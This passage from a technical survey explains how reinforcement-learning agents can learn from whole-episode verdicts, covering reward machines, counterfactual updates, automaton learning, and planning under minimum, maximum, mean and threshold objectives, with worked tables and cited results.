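In the 20-step example, a curriculum would reduce the million verdicts to 20. The agent would try one action in a one-step episode and learn from the verdict which action is correct. It would then keep the correct action and learn the second step the same way, and so on. But the overseer must be able to judge shortened episodes by the same standard. This is easy for chains of math problems, which have a checkable answer at every length, but may be impossible for a program that does nothing useful until all four modules work.

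Step labels would help even more. If the overseer marked each action as correct or wrong, a single episode would reveal the whole sequence, because a wrong action identifies the other one as correct. Such labels are expensive, so it helps to know how many an agent needs. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies processes in which each later step preserves only a fraction η of the signal that distinguishes good earlier steps from bad ones. The final result then contains usable evidence about a step only if few enough steps follow it.

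One example is a 50-stage semiconductor process with 10,000 test wafers. If η is 0.85, final tests can reveal problems up to about 47 stages back, so the manufacturer needs at least one intermediate check. If η is 0.90, the limit is 72 stages and final tests are enough. If all steps blur the signal equally, evenly spaced checks are best, because each check restarts the decay. To keep the number of samples manageable as a process gets longer, the number of checks must grow almost in proportion to its length.

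Emadi also shows that running many attempts from the same starting point is a poor substitute for checks if the outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of attempts is worth at most ten independent ones. But checks aren't always possible, since a step in a proof may look wrong until a later step justifies it. And labels on individual steps still have to be combined with the right aggregation rule. If each of 100 steps is correct 99% of the time, independently, an average of 99 steps are correct, but only 37% of episodes are free of mistakes.

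*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) also provides evidence that agents can learn long tasks from final outcomes alone. Its training recipe aims to obtain varied outcomes and limit how far the policy drifts. An open model with 14 billion parameters trained this way reached the top of the leaderboard for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. The same approach improved software repair.

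Suppose an agent attempts each task eight times and learns by comparing the attempts that passed with those that failed, so it needs some of both. If it passes half the time, it gets both on 99% of tasks. If it passes 1% or 99% of the time, it gets both on only about 8% of tasks, and at one pass in a million, on almost none.

The AppWorld agent trained on only 90 tasks in a standardized environment, so its success may not carry over to tasks that a model almost never passes at first. *Explore More, Drift Less* proposes, as future work, teaching the model more about the domain before reinforcement learning, which could make those first passes more common.

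## Which verdicts become step rewards once the agent has a memory?

To turn a history-dependent verdict into step rewards, an agent needs to remember only the part of the history that can still affect the verdict. Planning researchers have worked since the 1990s on finding that part automatically. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) studied non-Markovian reward decision processes (NMRDPs), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, but the reward may depend on the whole history so far. A whole-episode verdict is the case in which every reward before the last step is zero.

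Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Whether the robot should earn a reward for a pill depends on when the patient took the last one, which the current state may not show. The remedy is again to augment the state with notes on the history. The augmented process must offer the same actions with the same effects as the original, and every possible episode must earn the same reward at each step. If the robot earns a reward only the first time it reaches a goal, the notes need just one bit to record whether it has already been there.

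Bacchus and colleagues write the reward as a list of temporal logic formulas, each worth some number of points. The formulas can use operators such as "previously" and "since". One might be "the agent is releasing the program to its users now, has never released it before, and has run the tests at some point". An algorithm works out what the agent has to remember by splitting each formula into a part about the present and a part about the previous step. For example, "the agent has run the tests at some point" is true now if the agent is running them now or if the statement was already true one step ago, so one bit, updated at every step, is enough to track it.

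The 1996 method can produce the smallest equivalent process, but Thiébaux and colleagues point out that its preparatory phase can take time and memory exponential in the length of the formulas. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, instead add one variable for each relevant piece of history and let the planner ignore those it doesn't need. For example, a robot might earn a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. If the weather makes delivery too risky, the planner can ignore when the order came in.

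### A machine for "test first, deploy once"

A reward machine keeps the notes in a small automaton instead of a list of formulas. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by:

- a finite set of machine states, including a starting state u₀, and a separate set of terminal states;
- a set of events, with a labelling function that lists which events occur when action a takes the environment from s to s′;
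- a transition function δ_u, which gives the next machine state from the current one and the events;
- a reward function δ_r, which gives the step reward. In a simple reward machine, it is a number that depends only on the machine state and the events.

Suppose a maintainer passes an episode if the agent runs the tests before it deploys and deploys exactly once. Four machine states are enough to track this rule. Each entry below gives the next machine state and the reward.

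| Machine state | Agent runs the tests | Agent deploys | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested (start) | Tested, 0 | Failed, 0 | Untested, 0 |
| Tested | Tested, 0 | Deployed, +1 | Tested, 0 |
| Deployed | Deployed, 0 | Failed, −1 | Deployed, 0 |
| Failed (terminal) | Failed, 0 | Failed, 0 | Failed, 0 |

Here are a passing and a failing episode, with the machine state after each step.

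| Step | Passing episode | Machine state | Reward | Failing episode | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit | Untested | 0 | Edit | Untested | 0 |
| 2 | Test | Tested | 0 | Test | Tested | 0 |
| 3 | Edit | Tested | 0 | Deploy | Deployed | +1 |
| 4 | Deploy | Deployed | +1 | Edit | Deployed | 0 |
| 5 | Nothing | Deployed | 0 | Deploy | Failed | −1 |
| Total | | | 1 | | | 0 |

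In each episode, the step rewards add up to the verdict. Deploying earns 1, 0 or −1 depending on the machine state, so no step reward based only on the screen could do the same. The machine also makes a gap in the rule easy to find. In the passing episode, the agent edited the program after testing it, which a stricter maintainer might not allow. The designer can enforce the stricter rule by adding an "edit" event that returns the machine from "tested" to "untested", and the episode then fails.

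The rewards cancel because the verdict is their undiscounted sum. With a discount factor of 0.9, a second deployment two steps after the first would subtract only 0.81, leaving a failed episode with a total reward of 0.19. A designer who discounts rewards should give the reward for a pass only at the end of the episode.

The pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state is Markov, as with the monitor described earlier. Given the pair and an action a, the environment draws s′ using only s and a. The machine then moves to δ_u(u, events), where the events depend only on s, a and s′, and outputs a reward that depends on the same quantities. None of this depends on anything earlier in the episode, so the ordinary Bellman recursion works on the pairs.

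### Learning several lessons from one step

An agent that treats each pair as an unrelated state wastes much of what it learns. If it deploys too early and fails, it learns that deploying is bad in "untested" but learns nothing about deploying in "tested", although the program's buttons work the same way in both.

An agent that knows the machine can work out what the same step would have earned from every other machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. It can be added to Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q of how much each action is worth in each state. After a step from s to s′, CRM makes one update for every machine state u:

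Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α[r + γ · max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a)].

Here r and u′ are the reward and next machine state that the machine would have produced from u, α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the next action a′. If u′ is terminal, the future term is zero. The agent thus learns from one premature deployment that deploying earns 0 in "untested", 1 in "tested" and −1 in "deployed". The invented experiences are accurate because the environment's dynamics don't depend on the machine state. With a table of values and enough exploration, CRM converges to an optimal policy.

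Toro Icarte and colleagues compared CRM with ordinary learning on the pairs and with HRM, a hierarchical method that learns a separate policy for each arrow between machine states and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. In a simulated office with four delivery and patrol tasks, CRM quickly learned to solve all four optimally over 60 trials. HRM learned faster at first but settled on worse policies, because each lower-level policy is trained to finish its own stage as soon as possible. For example, the agent goes to the nearest coffee machine even if a more distant one is closer to the office where it has to deliver the coffee.

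The difference was larger for a simulated cheetah-like robot that had to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps. It earned 1,000 points per lap, minus a small penalty for using force. By the end of training, the robot completed about nine laps per episode with CRM and about six with HRM, averaged over 20 runs. With CRM it learned to brake before each turn, while with HRM it ran at full speed and overshot. Ordinary learning on the pairs was still no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

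CRM helps less when the stages follow one another along a single route. In a second task, the robot had to pass a chain of markers and received the 1,000 points only at the last one. HRM learned to get there in under 90 steps. CRM needed 120 in some runs and was unreliable, because imagining the robot in another machine state brought it no closer to the reward. HRM's bonuses for moving between machine states gave it feedback at every marker. The final reward in this task resembles a single verdict, and the written rule provided the intermediate feedback missing from that reward.

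A reward machine can also supply frequent rewards without changing which policies are best. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the value of each machine state as if the agent could trigger events at will, then reward the agent for changes in that value. This sped up CRM and ordinary learning in the grid worlds but didn't help in the continuous environments. In one coffee-delivery task, the agent even receives 0.9 for breaking a decoration, which ends the episode without the delivery reward. But breaking it gains the agent nothing, because an agent that wanders about without coffee receives 0.09 at every step, which is also worth 0.9 in the long run at a discount factor of 0.9. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* obtains frequent rewards in another way, with a temporal logic in which an episode can satisfy a formula to a degree.

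### How much experience a known machine saves

More recent algorithms keep the environment and the machine apart when they build a model of the task. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, adapt R-Max, an older algorithm that treats an action as maximally rewarding until the agent has tried it a set number of times, m. With S environment states, A actions and U machine states, R-Max has to collect on the order of

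S · U · A · m

observations if it treats every pair as a separate state. Their version, QR-Max, learns the environment once and the machine once. If the machine is deterministic, one observation of each of its transitions is enough, so the number falls to

S · A · m + S · U.

In a grid with 100 cells, four actions and five machine states, and with m = 39 as in their experiments, this is 16,100 observations instead of 78,000. The following table shows the average number of steps, over ten runs, that each algorithm needed before its policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. QRM is the predecessor of CRM and makes the same updates when the values are stored in a table, as they are here.

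| Task | R-Max | QRM | QR-Max | QR-Max given the machine's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a letter and a coffee and deliver both (10 × 10 grid) | 49,759 | 162,040 | 14,483 | 4,150 |
| Office with walls and fragile ornaments (12 × 9) | 272,080 | 225,140 | 24,222 | 3,125 |
| Maze with a good and a regular coffee machine (15 × 15) | 82,000 | 9,910,340 | 20,150 | 5,630 |

QRM did so badly in the maze because giving an agent the rule doesn't by itself make it explore. The agent kept going to the nearer coffee machine, whose coffee earned 1 point on delivery, while coffee from the other earned 1,000.

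Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret*, prove a similar saving for machines that move partly by chance, such as a door that may need several swipes of a card. They count regret over T steps instead of over episodes. If E is the largest number of event combinations that matter in any machine state, one version of their algorithm has regret of order

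√((U²E + S²A) · T),

while a comparable algorithm that ignores the structure has regret of order √(U²S²A · T). Both bounds leave out logarithms and a shared factor for how long it can take to get from one pair to another. With 100 environment states, four actions, ten machine states and five event combinations, the first bound is about a tenth of the second.

In both papers, the agent sees the current machine state and receives the machine's rewards as they occur. This is reasonable if someone has written the machine down, since a program can run it alongside the agent, but not if the rule is unwritten and only a maintainer knows it.

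### What a finite machine cannot remember

A reward machine can capture only regular properties, which are those that an automaton with finitely many states can check. These include sequences, loops and conditions, but not unlimited counting. For example, if the agent must close exactly as many files as it opens, the machine needs a different state for each possible number of open files. If that number has no limit, no finite machine is large enough. The temporal logic that Bacchus and colleagues use can express even fewer properties. Thiébaux and colleagues note that it can't express "the condition held at every step, and the number of steps was even", although a machine with three states can check this.

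If every episode has at most H steps, a finite machine can reproduce any verdict by storing the full history, though this takes the large number of states described earlier. Tracking open files takes far fewer. An agent with 20 steps can have between 0 and 20 files open, so there are only 21 possible counts. The agent could also store the count as a running number.

Other verdicts need a much larger memory. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps and passes only if the last ten actions repeat the first ten in the same order. After ten steps, each of the 1,024 possible histories requires a different continuation, so the memory needs at least 1,024 states. The same test over 40 steps needs more than a million. Even a rule that is short to state can need a large memory. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that a rule about what was true k steps ago can require k bits,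 or 2^k combinations, because the agent has to keep the last k results until each becomes relevant.

### When nobody has written the machine down

An agent can learn the wrong behavior if it doesn't account for how its rewards depend on history. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) describes a robot that is rewarded for making coffee only if someone has asked for it. If the state doesn't record earlier requests, the robot may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how common requests are and how much effort making coffee takes.

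One of Gaon and Brafman's remedies is to infer an automaton from recorded episodes. The algorithm starts with a tree that has a separate state for every recorded beginning of an episode, then merges states unless the records conflict with the merger. Suppose "test, deploy" passes, while "deploy" and "test, deploy, deploy" fail. The algorithm can't merge the starting state with the state after "test", because deploying fails from the start but passes right after a test. If the record of "deploy" were missing, the algorithm could merge the two states, and the resulting automaton would let the agent deploy without testing. Gaon and Brafman warn that a wrong merger, especially an early one, can change the final automaton dramatically.

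More data doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Gaon and Brafman cite classical results showing that finding the exact automaton from an arbitrary set of labelled examples is computationally hard, and that under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can reliably learn even a good approximation.

Learning the automaton is much easier if the agent can ask about episodes it chooses. Dana Angluin's classical algorithm L* asks a teacher whether a particular sequence passes and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton.

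In Gaon and Brafman's version, the agent has to answer these questions itself. It tries to carry out the requested sequence, which may take many attempts if the environment is partly random, and looks for counterexamples while it explores. They prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy in the limit. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the agent already knows the environment's dynamics, so it can calculate which actions are most likely to produce the requested sequence. An expert also names an average reward that the agent should be able to reach. If the best policy under the proposed machine earns less than that, the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample.

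L* asks only a polynomial number of questions, but answering one of them can require an exponential search. In the earlier all-success example, only one sequence of 20 two-way choices passes. An automaton with 22 states can recognize it, with one state for each number of correct choices so far and one for failure. L*'s first hypothesis might be that every episode fails. The only counterexample is the correct sequence. A teacher could supply it, but an agent that has to find it faces the same search as before, about 524,000 attempts on average.

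A teacher can also compare episodes instead of scoring them. REMAP, the algorithm in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023), replaces the values in L*'s table with unknowns. It sorts the sequences by asking which of two is better and gives tied sequences the same unknown. A constraint solver then finds values that fit the answers. The teacher still has to score some sequences, because each counterexample must come with its true value.

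REMAP proposes at most n + v − 1 automata, where n is the number of states and v the number of possible values, so it proposes at most five for the deployment rule, which has four states and two verdicts. If a perfect teacher checks the proposals, the result is always correct. If the teacher can only test proposals on random episodes, Hsiung and colleagues' formula calls for about 2,540 test episodes in total to reach 95% confidence that the final automaton misjudges at most 1% of episodes. That 1% applies to episodes like the random ones, and an agent trained on the automaton may concentrate on the episodes the automaton misjudges.

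A single wrong label can make every small machine inconsistent with the data, and an algorithm that requires a perfect fit will add states to explain the noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (longer version October 2025) lets each transition give a random reward. In its example, an agent sells ore at a price that varies with purity and the market. The algorithm looks for the smallest machine whose average rewards are all within a known distance of the observed ones, and replaces the machine when new data contradict it.

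This works only if the noise is too small to obscure the difference between two average rewards, so the method suits pass/fail verdicts poorly. Suppose a maintainer passes careful repairs 90% of the time and careless ones 60% of the time. Every verdict is 0 or 1, so a machine that assigns both kinds an average of 0.5 is within 0.5 of every verdict and fits the data. To distinguish them, the agent would have to repeat episodes and compare pass rates. If it collected 20 verdicts on one kind of repair and classified that kind as careful when at least 16 passed, it would misclassify careful repairs about 4% of the time and careless ones about 5% of the time. At 20 verdicts per sequence, an algorithm that queries hundreds of sequences would need thousands of verdicts.

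Seeing only the final verdict makes inference harder even without noise. In Gaon and Brafman, Rens and colleagues, and the work on stochastic machines, the agent observes a reward after each step. With such rewards, the failing episode in the earlier table would show +1 at the first deployment and −1 at the second, which reveals exactly where the machine changed state. From the verdict alone, the agent learns only that something in the five steps was wrong, so to locate the mistake it needs verdicts on variations of the episode, such as one that stops after the first deployment.

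**Recognizing the events.** So far we have assumed that the agent knows when an event occurs, but it may have to learn this. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) study agents that know the automaton but see only images, and must learn which event each image shows. They train a neural network to recognize events by checking whether the rewards the automaton would give if the network's guesses were right match the observed ones.

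Different guesses can fit the rewards equally well. In one of their tasks, the agent has to visit a pickaxe, a lava cell and a door in any order. A network that confuses the pickaxe with the door still predicts every reward correctly. The mistake is harmless in this task but would matter if a designer reused the network for a rule about doors alone.

### Learning the memory from verdicts

A neural network can also learn what to remember without any list of events. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, assume, like Kausik and colleagues, that the judge has a hidden state, h, that changes during the episode. It can also stand for a fact that the agent's state omits. The score for the episode is

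R(τ) = r(s₁, a₁, h₁) + r(s₂, a₂, h₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H, h_H),

where each h depends on the previous one and on the current state and action. Neither the rewards nor the hidden states appear in the data. Early and colleagues fit both at once with an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a list of numbers at each step, by minimizing the squared error in the total score.

The tests used five tasks in which a program supplied the scores. In the Key task, an agent earns points for time spent in a treasure zone, but only after collecting a key from another zone. The agent's state contains only its position, so the Markov baseline has to give the treasure zone the same value with and without the key. The baseline's mean squared error in predicting the score was 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the best overall recurrent model. These correspond to typical errors of about 2.8 and 0.6 points.

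A model that predicts total scores well can still give poor step rewards. One of the recurrent models predicted only the total during training, and the researchers calculated its step rewards afterwards from the change in its prediction. It had the lowest error for total scores in the Key task, 0.36, but its error for step rewards was about ten times that of the best overall model. The same happened in a harder task where a spacecraft had to land, wait for 50 steps, then take off and hover. The model again predicted total scores best, but agents trained on it almost never learned to hover, while those trained on the best overall model did.

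The agents needed the memory as well as the rewards. Early and colleagues gave them the network's hidden state as part of their state. Agents trained on the true rewards without the hidden information performed poorly. In the spacecraft task and one other, agents with the learned memory did better than agents with the true one, perhaps because the learned memory was easier to use.

The method also tolerated noise. On nearly every measure, Early and colleagues had to shuffle at least 30% of the scores before the best overall model did as badly as the Markov baseline did with clean ones. But they used numerical scores instead of passes and fails, and no human judges. They also knew in advance that two numbers were enough for the memory in every task, so they could plot the hidden states and see that, in the Key task, the states where the agent had the key lay apart from those where it didn't.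 A designer who doesn't know how much a judge remembers would probably need a larger memory, which is harder to check by plotting.

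## How can an agent plan for a threshold, a worst step or a best step?

An agent doesn't have to learn what to remember if it sees a score for every step and knows how the overseer combines the scores. For example, a maintainer might score each edit to a program and take the worst score as the verdict, because users will run into the program's weakest part. Another overseer might use the best score, the mean, or whether the total reaches a threshold. Under any of these rules, the agent only needs to keep one or two running numbers.

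### Why "min" can't simply replace "plus"

The Bellman recursion adds the current reward to the average value of what comes later. If nothing happens by chance, an agent can plan for an episode judged by its worst or best step by replacing "plus" with "min" or "max". For example, the minimum of 4, 6 and 3 is the smaller of 4 and the later minimum, 3. Raising the later minimum never makes the episode worse.

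The altered recursion fails when outcomes are random, because it compares the current score with an average of what follows instead of averaging the minimum or maximum over the possible outcomes. Suppose the first edit scores 5 and the second will score 10 or 0 with equal probability. The second score averages 5, so the altered recursion gives both the worst and the best step a value of 5. But the worst score will be 5 or 0, which averages 2.5, and the best will be 10 or 5, which averages 7.5. In general, the altered recursion can overestimate a worst step and underestimate a best one. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* traces this mistake to an early method for maximizing the best reward, by Quah and Quek.

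The mistake can also lead to wrong decisions, as in the two-step problem from *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*. Restated as a repair, the problem begins with an edit that scores 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a cautious edit that scores 0 and a rewrite that scores 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. The verdict is the lower of the two steps' scores.

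| Second edit | Average verdict after a first score of 1 | Average verdict after a first score of −1 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Always the rewrite | 0.7 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Rewrite after 1, cautious after −1 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.15 |

The altered recursion compares the actions only by their average second score, which is 0.7 for the rewrite and 0 for the cautious edit. It therefore always picks the rewrite and gets −0.2. After a first score of −1, it values the rewrite at min(−1, 0.7) = −1, as if the rewrite carried no risk.

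*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives* reports an even lower result, −0.5, for an older method of this kind. That figure seems to come from assigning the end of the episode a value of 0, as one would for a sum. The rewrite's possible score of 1 then counts as min(1, 0) = 0, the rewrite's average drops to −0.2, and the recursion always picks the cautious edit. For a minimum, the end should have a value of plus infinity so that it never affects the result. With that correction the method gets −0.2, still below −0.15.

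### Paying the change in the running minimum

The remedy is to put the running minimum m in the state and pay the agent for changes in it. If r₁, r₂, … are the scores, the first step sets m₁ = r₁ and earns r₁. At every later step h,

m_h = min(m_{h−1}, r_h),

step reward = m_h − m_{h−1} = min(0, r_h − m_{h−1}).

The rewards telescope, so they add up to the final minimum. The same method works for the maximum and the mean. Here it is for an episode with scores of 3, 5, 1 and 2:

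| Score | Running minimum | Reward | Running maximum | Reward | Running mean | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.75 | −0.25 |
| Total | | 1 | | 5 | | 2.75 |

In the two-step problem, if the running minimum is 1, the cautious edit lowers it by 1 and the rewrite lowers it by 0.3 on average. If the running minimum is −1, the cautious edit leaves it unchanged and the rewrite lowers it by 0.1 on average. An agent that maximizes these rewards therefore correctly chooses the rewrite in the first case and the cautious edit in the second.

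The memory is usually small. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the running minimum has 11 possible values, however long the episode. The mean needs both a total and a count of steps. (The formula for the mean printed in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives* divides by one step too many, which would distort comparisons between episodes of different lengths.) Some rules have no fixed-size summary, and *Recursive Reward Aggregation* gives the median as an example.

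Each rule also affects the agent's attitude to risk, as the reward formulas show. An agent that plans for its worst step becomes cautious after a bad step, because later steps can lower the minimum but can't raise it. An agent that plans for its best step becomes bolder as its best score rises, because a low score can't reduce that best. Suppose it can take a certain 3, or a gamble that gives 6 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. If its best score so far is 0, the certain 3 raises it by 3 and the gamble raises it by 2.4 on average. If its best score is already 2, the certain 3 adds only 1 and the gamble adds 1.6 on average.

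### Guarantees and experiments

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives* proves that, for every policy, the average total of the new rewards equals the average verdict. The equality holds whether or not the environment involves chance, so any standard learning algorithm can use the new states and rewards and keep its usual guarantees.

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* changes the recursion and keeps the states and rewards the same. Its theorem on optimal policies assumes deterministic dynamics. For stochastic environments, it gives a recursion for the whole distribution of outcomes under a fixed policy, but leaves convergence to future work. The two-step problem requires the agent to act differently after a 1 than after a −1, which it can't do without extra memory.

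For the mean, backward recursion can fail even when the dynamics are deterministic. Suppose an agent scored 0 on its first step and can finish with either one step worth 5 or three steps worth 4 each. Backward recursion picks the single step because it has the higher mean over the remaining steps, and the whole episode averages 2.5. The three steps would have given an episode average of 3. The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that one policy is best from every state.

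In a simulated moon landing with random wind, *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives* penalized the spacecraft's highest speed during the episode. Agents trained on this exact penalty consistently achieved a better trade-off between speed and landing score than agents penalized at every step for the square of their speed.

The method also helped in searches where only the best result matters. In a task that involved simplifying diagrams of quantum processes, an agent rewarded for the best diagram it found along the way needed about half as much training to reach the best performance as one that maximized the sum of improvements. It could pass through worse diagrams on its way to a better one without losing reward, and it explored more. In ten tasks on quantum error correction, the method brought negligible gains in finding new codes, but in preparing states it raised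 average performance over the course of training by 3% to 62%. Learning started slowly when episodes had many hundreds of steps, perhaps because an agent that keeps making things worse receives a reward of 0 at almost every step.

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* shows how much the choice of rule affects an agent's behavior in another version of the moon landing. Agents trained on the minimum reward descended cautiously, while those trained on the maximum reward used aggressive thrust and risked crashing. Agents trained on the sum of the rewards minus their variance stayed in the air until the mission ended, because landing and crashing both produce extreme rewards.

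Both papers also trained agents to invest in 11 stock-market sectors and maximize the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return divided by its standard deviation. Agents rewarded for changes in the exact ratio reached 13.3 in the training years, compared with 10.5 for agents rewarded using an older approximation, but did no better in later test years. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* reports a test ratio of 1.12 for its own method and 0.48 for the method with memory. With five runs each and standard deviations of 0.92 and 0.79, this difference could easily be chance.

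### Reaching a total

Many goals depend on whether a total reaches a threshold. Haase and Kiefer point out in *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) that someone who doesn't want to be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus, even if the bus is faster on average.

As with the attitudes to risk discussed earlier, the agent needs only its running total as memory and earns a single reward at the last step, here 1 for a pass. For the earlier choice between a cautious edit (1 point) and a bold rewrite (3 points with probability 0.4), with 3 points needed to pass, planning backwards gives the best next action and the chance of passing:

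| Points so far | One module left | Two modules left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rewrite, 40% | Rewrite, 64% |
| 1 | Rewrite, 40% | Cautious edit, 100% |
| 2 | Cautious edit, 100% | Cautious edit, 100% |

An agent with 1 point is behind if one module is left, but on course if two are. If it maximized its average points instead, then with two modules left it would attempt the rewrite both times and pass only 64% of the time.

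The agent avoids risk when it is ahead because extra points can't improve a pass, while a loss could turn it into a fail. When every safe option would fail, it accepts a gamble that might pass, even if the gamble lowers its average total. Xu and Mannor give an example in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*. An agent first gains or loses 1 point with equal probability. It can then stop, or take a gamble that gains 1 or loses 2 with equal probability, which lowers its average total by half a point. It passes if its total is at least 0. It passes half the time if it always stops or always gambles, and 75% of the time if it stops when ahead and gambles when behind.

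They also prove that acting at random doesn't improve an agent's chance of reaching its target.

### How hard is the planning?

Xu and Mannor prove that planning for a target total is NP-hard, so no algorithm is fast on every instance unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, in which someone has to choose items worth at least V in total without exceeding a weight limit W. In their decision process, the agent considers one item at a time and either skips it or takes it and earns its value. After taking an item of weight w, the agent continues safely with probability 1/2^w and otherwise receives a huge penalty.

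Taking items of weight 1 and 2 avoids the penalty with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, or 1/2³. In general, this probability is 1/2 raised to the total weight. An agent can therefore earn V with probability at least 1/2^W exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. An algorithm that always found the best policy quickly would also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

Haase and Kiefer study costs that must stay within a budget and prove stronger results. If the process never returns to a state it has left, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the process can return, the problem is EXP-complete, so provably no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

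The difficulty in these results comes from large, precise numbers. With whole-number rewards from 0 to 10, a 20-step episode has only 201 possible totals, so backward planning with the total in the state is easy. With rewards of up to a million dollars per step, recorded to the cent, the same episode has about two billion possible totals. If rewards can't be negative, the agent can also stop counting once it reaches the threshold, so it has only four totals to track for a repair that needs 3 points.

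For fractional rewards, Xu and Mannor round each reward down to a grid, much as the planner for logistic verdicts rounded its running score. With a grid spacing of 0.05, rounding loses less than 1 point in total over 20 steps. The resulting policy reaches the bar at least as often as any policy reaches a bar 1 point higher. The method may still miss a policy that only just reaches the bar.

### One agent for many targets

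The methods above need a new plan for each threshold. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) train a single agent that can pursue many targets. The agent keeps track of a number called the stock, which starts at minus the target and rises or falls with each reward. With a target of 3, the stock starts at −3 and ends at 0 if the agent earns exactly 3 points.

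For each state, stock and action, the agent estimates the whole distribution of the rewards still to come, not just their average. It then picks the action with the highest average of f(stock + later rewards), where f expresses the goal. For a threshold, f is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. For an exact total, f is minus the distance from 0.

In episodes of limited length without discounting, this planning method finds the best policy for any such f. Ordinary reinforcement learning does too if the state includes the stock and each step's reward is the change in f, as long as these rewards have finite averages. Planning with distributions can also handle some goals that aren't averages, such as treating any chance of a negative total as complete failure.

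Thresholds can make planning fail if episodes have no time limit and the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent wants a total above 0 and can either press a button, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or wait and earn nothing. Pressing the button later still gives a total above 0, so waiting one more step always looks as good as pressing it now. A planner that breaks ties in favor of waiting never presses the button. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their method avoids such failures if f has no jumps, its slope is bounded, and discounting doesn't change which outcomes f favors.

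The researchers tested whether a trained agent could hit exact target scores in the video game Pong, with episodes cut to 25 seconds. The same agent was used for every target. For targets from −4 to 2, its discounted score was off by less than 0.3 on average. For a target of 4, it averaged only 2.3, perhaps because the training data contained too few high scores. The agent learned from each recorded step as if it had started with many different stocks, as CRM did with machine states. Without this, the researchers couldn't reproduce the results.

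### When an overseer would dislike the gambling

Whether gambling is acceptable depends on what happens after a failure. If the maintainer discards failed repairs, a botched rewrite does no more harm than a cautious edit that falls short. Ávila Pires and colleagues make a similar point about scientific discovery, where an exceptional solution is very valuable and researchers can throw away the poor ones. But a pass/fail verdict gives the same 0 to a repair that misses by one point and to one that deletes customers' records. If the agent's edits immediately affect a program in use, the overseer has good reason to object to a last-minute gamble.

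The agent also gets no guidance from the verdict once the result is settled. In one experiment, Ávila Pires and colleagues trained an agent to seek rare, very high totals. If its first gamble failed, those totals were out of reach, so every action had the same value and the agent moved at random. It ended with nothing in about 3% of episodes, although it could always have taken a route that earned something.

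One remedy is to penalize the agent for each point it falls short of the target. In Xu and Mannor's example, an agent that is behind falls 1 point short if it stops and an average of 1.5 points short (either 0 or 3) if it gambles. An agent that minimizes its average shortfall therefore stops, but stopping lowers its success rate from 75% to 50%.

The overseer could also set a floor. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) covers planning to reach a target before entering a forbidden region. For example, an investor may want to reach a level of wealth without dropping below a baseline. This rules out dangerous routes to a pass. But if falling below the floor counts the same as any other fail, an agent that would fail anyway has no reason to stay above the floor.

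A third option is to maximize the average total while requiring a minimum success rate. Xu and Mannor show that the best policy may then have to choose some actions at random. In their example, an agent that always stops has an average total of 0 and a success rate of 50%, while one that gambles whenever it is behind has an average total of −0.25 and a success rate of 75%. If the overseer requires 60%, the agent should gamble with 40% probability when it is behind, which lowers its average total by 0.1.

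## What changes when the judge rewards variety, coverage or balance?

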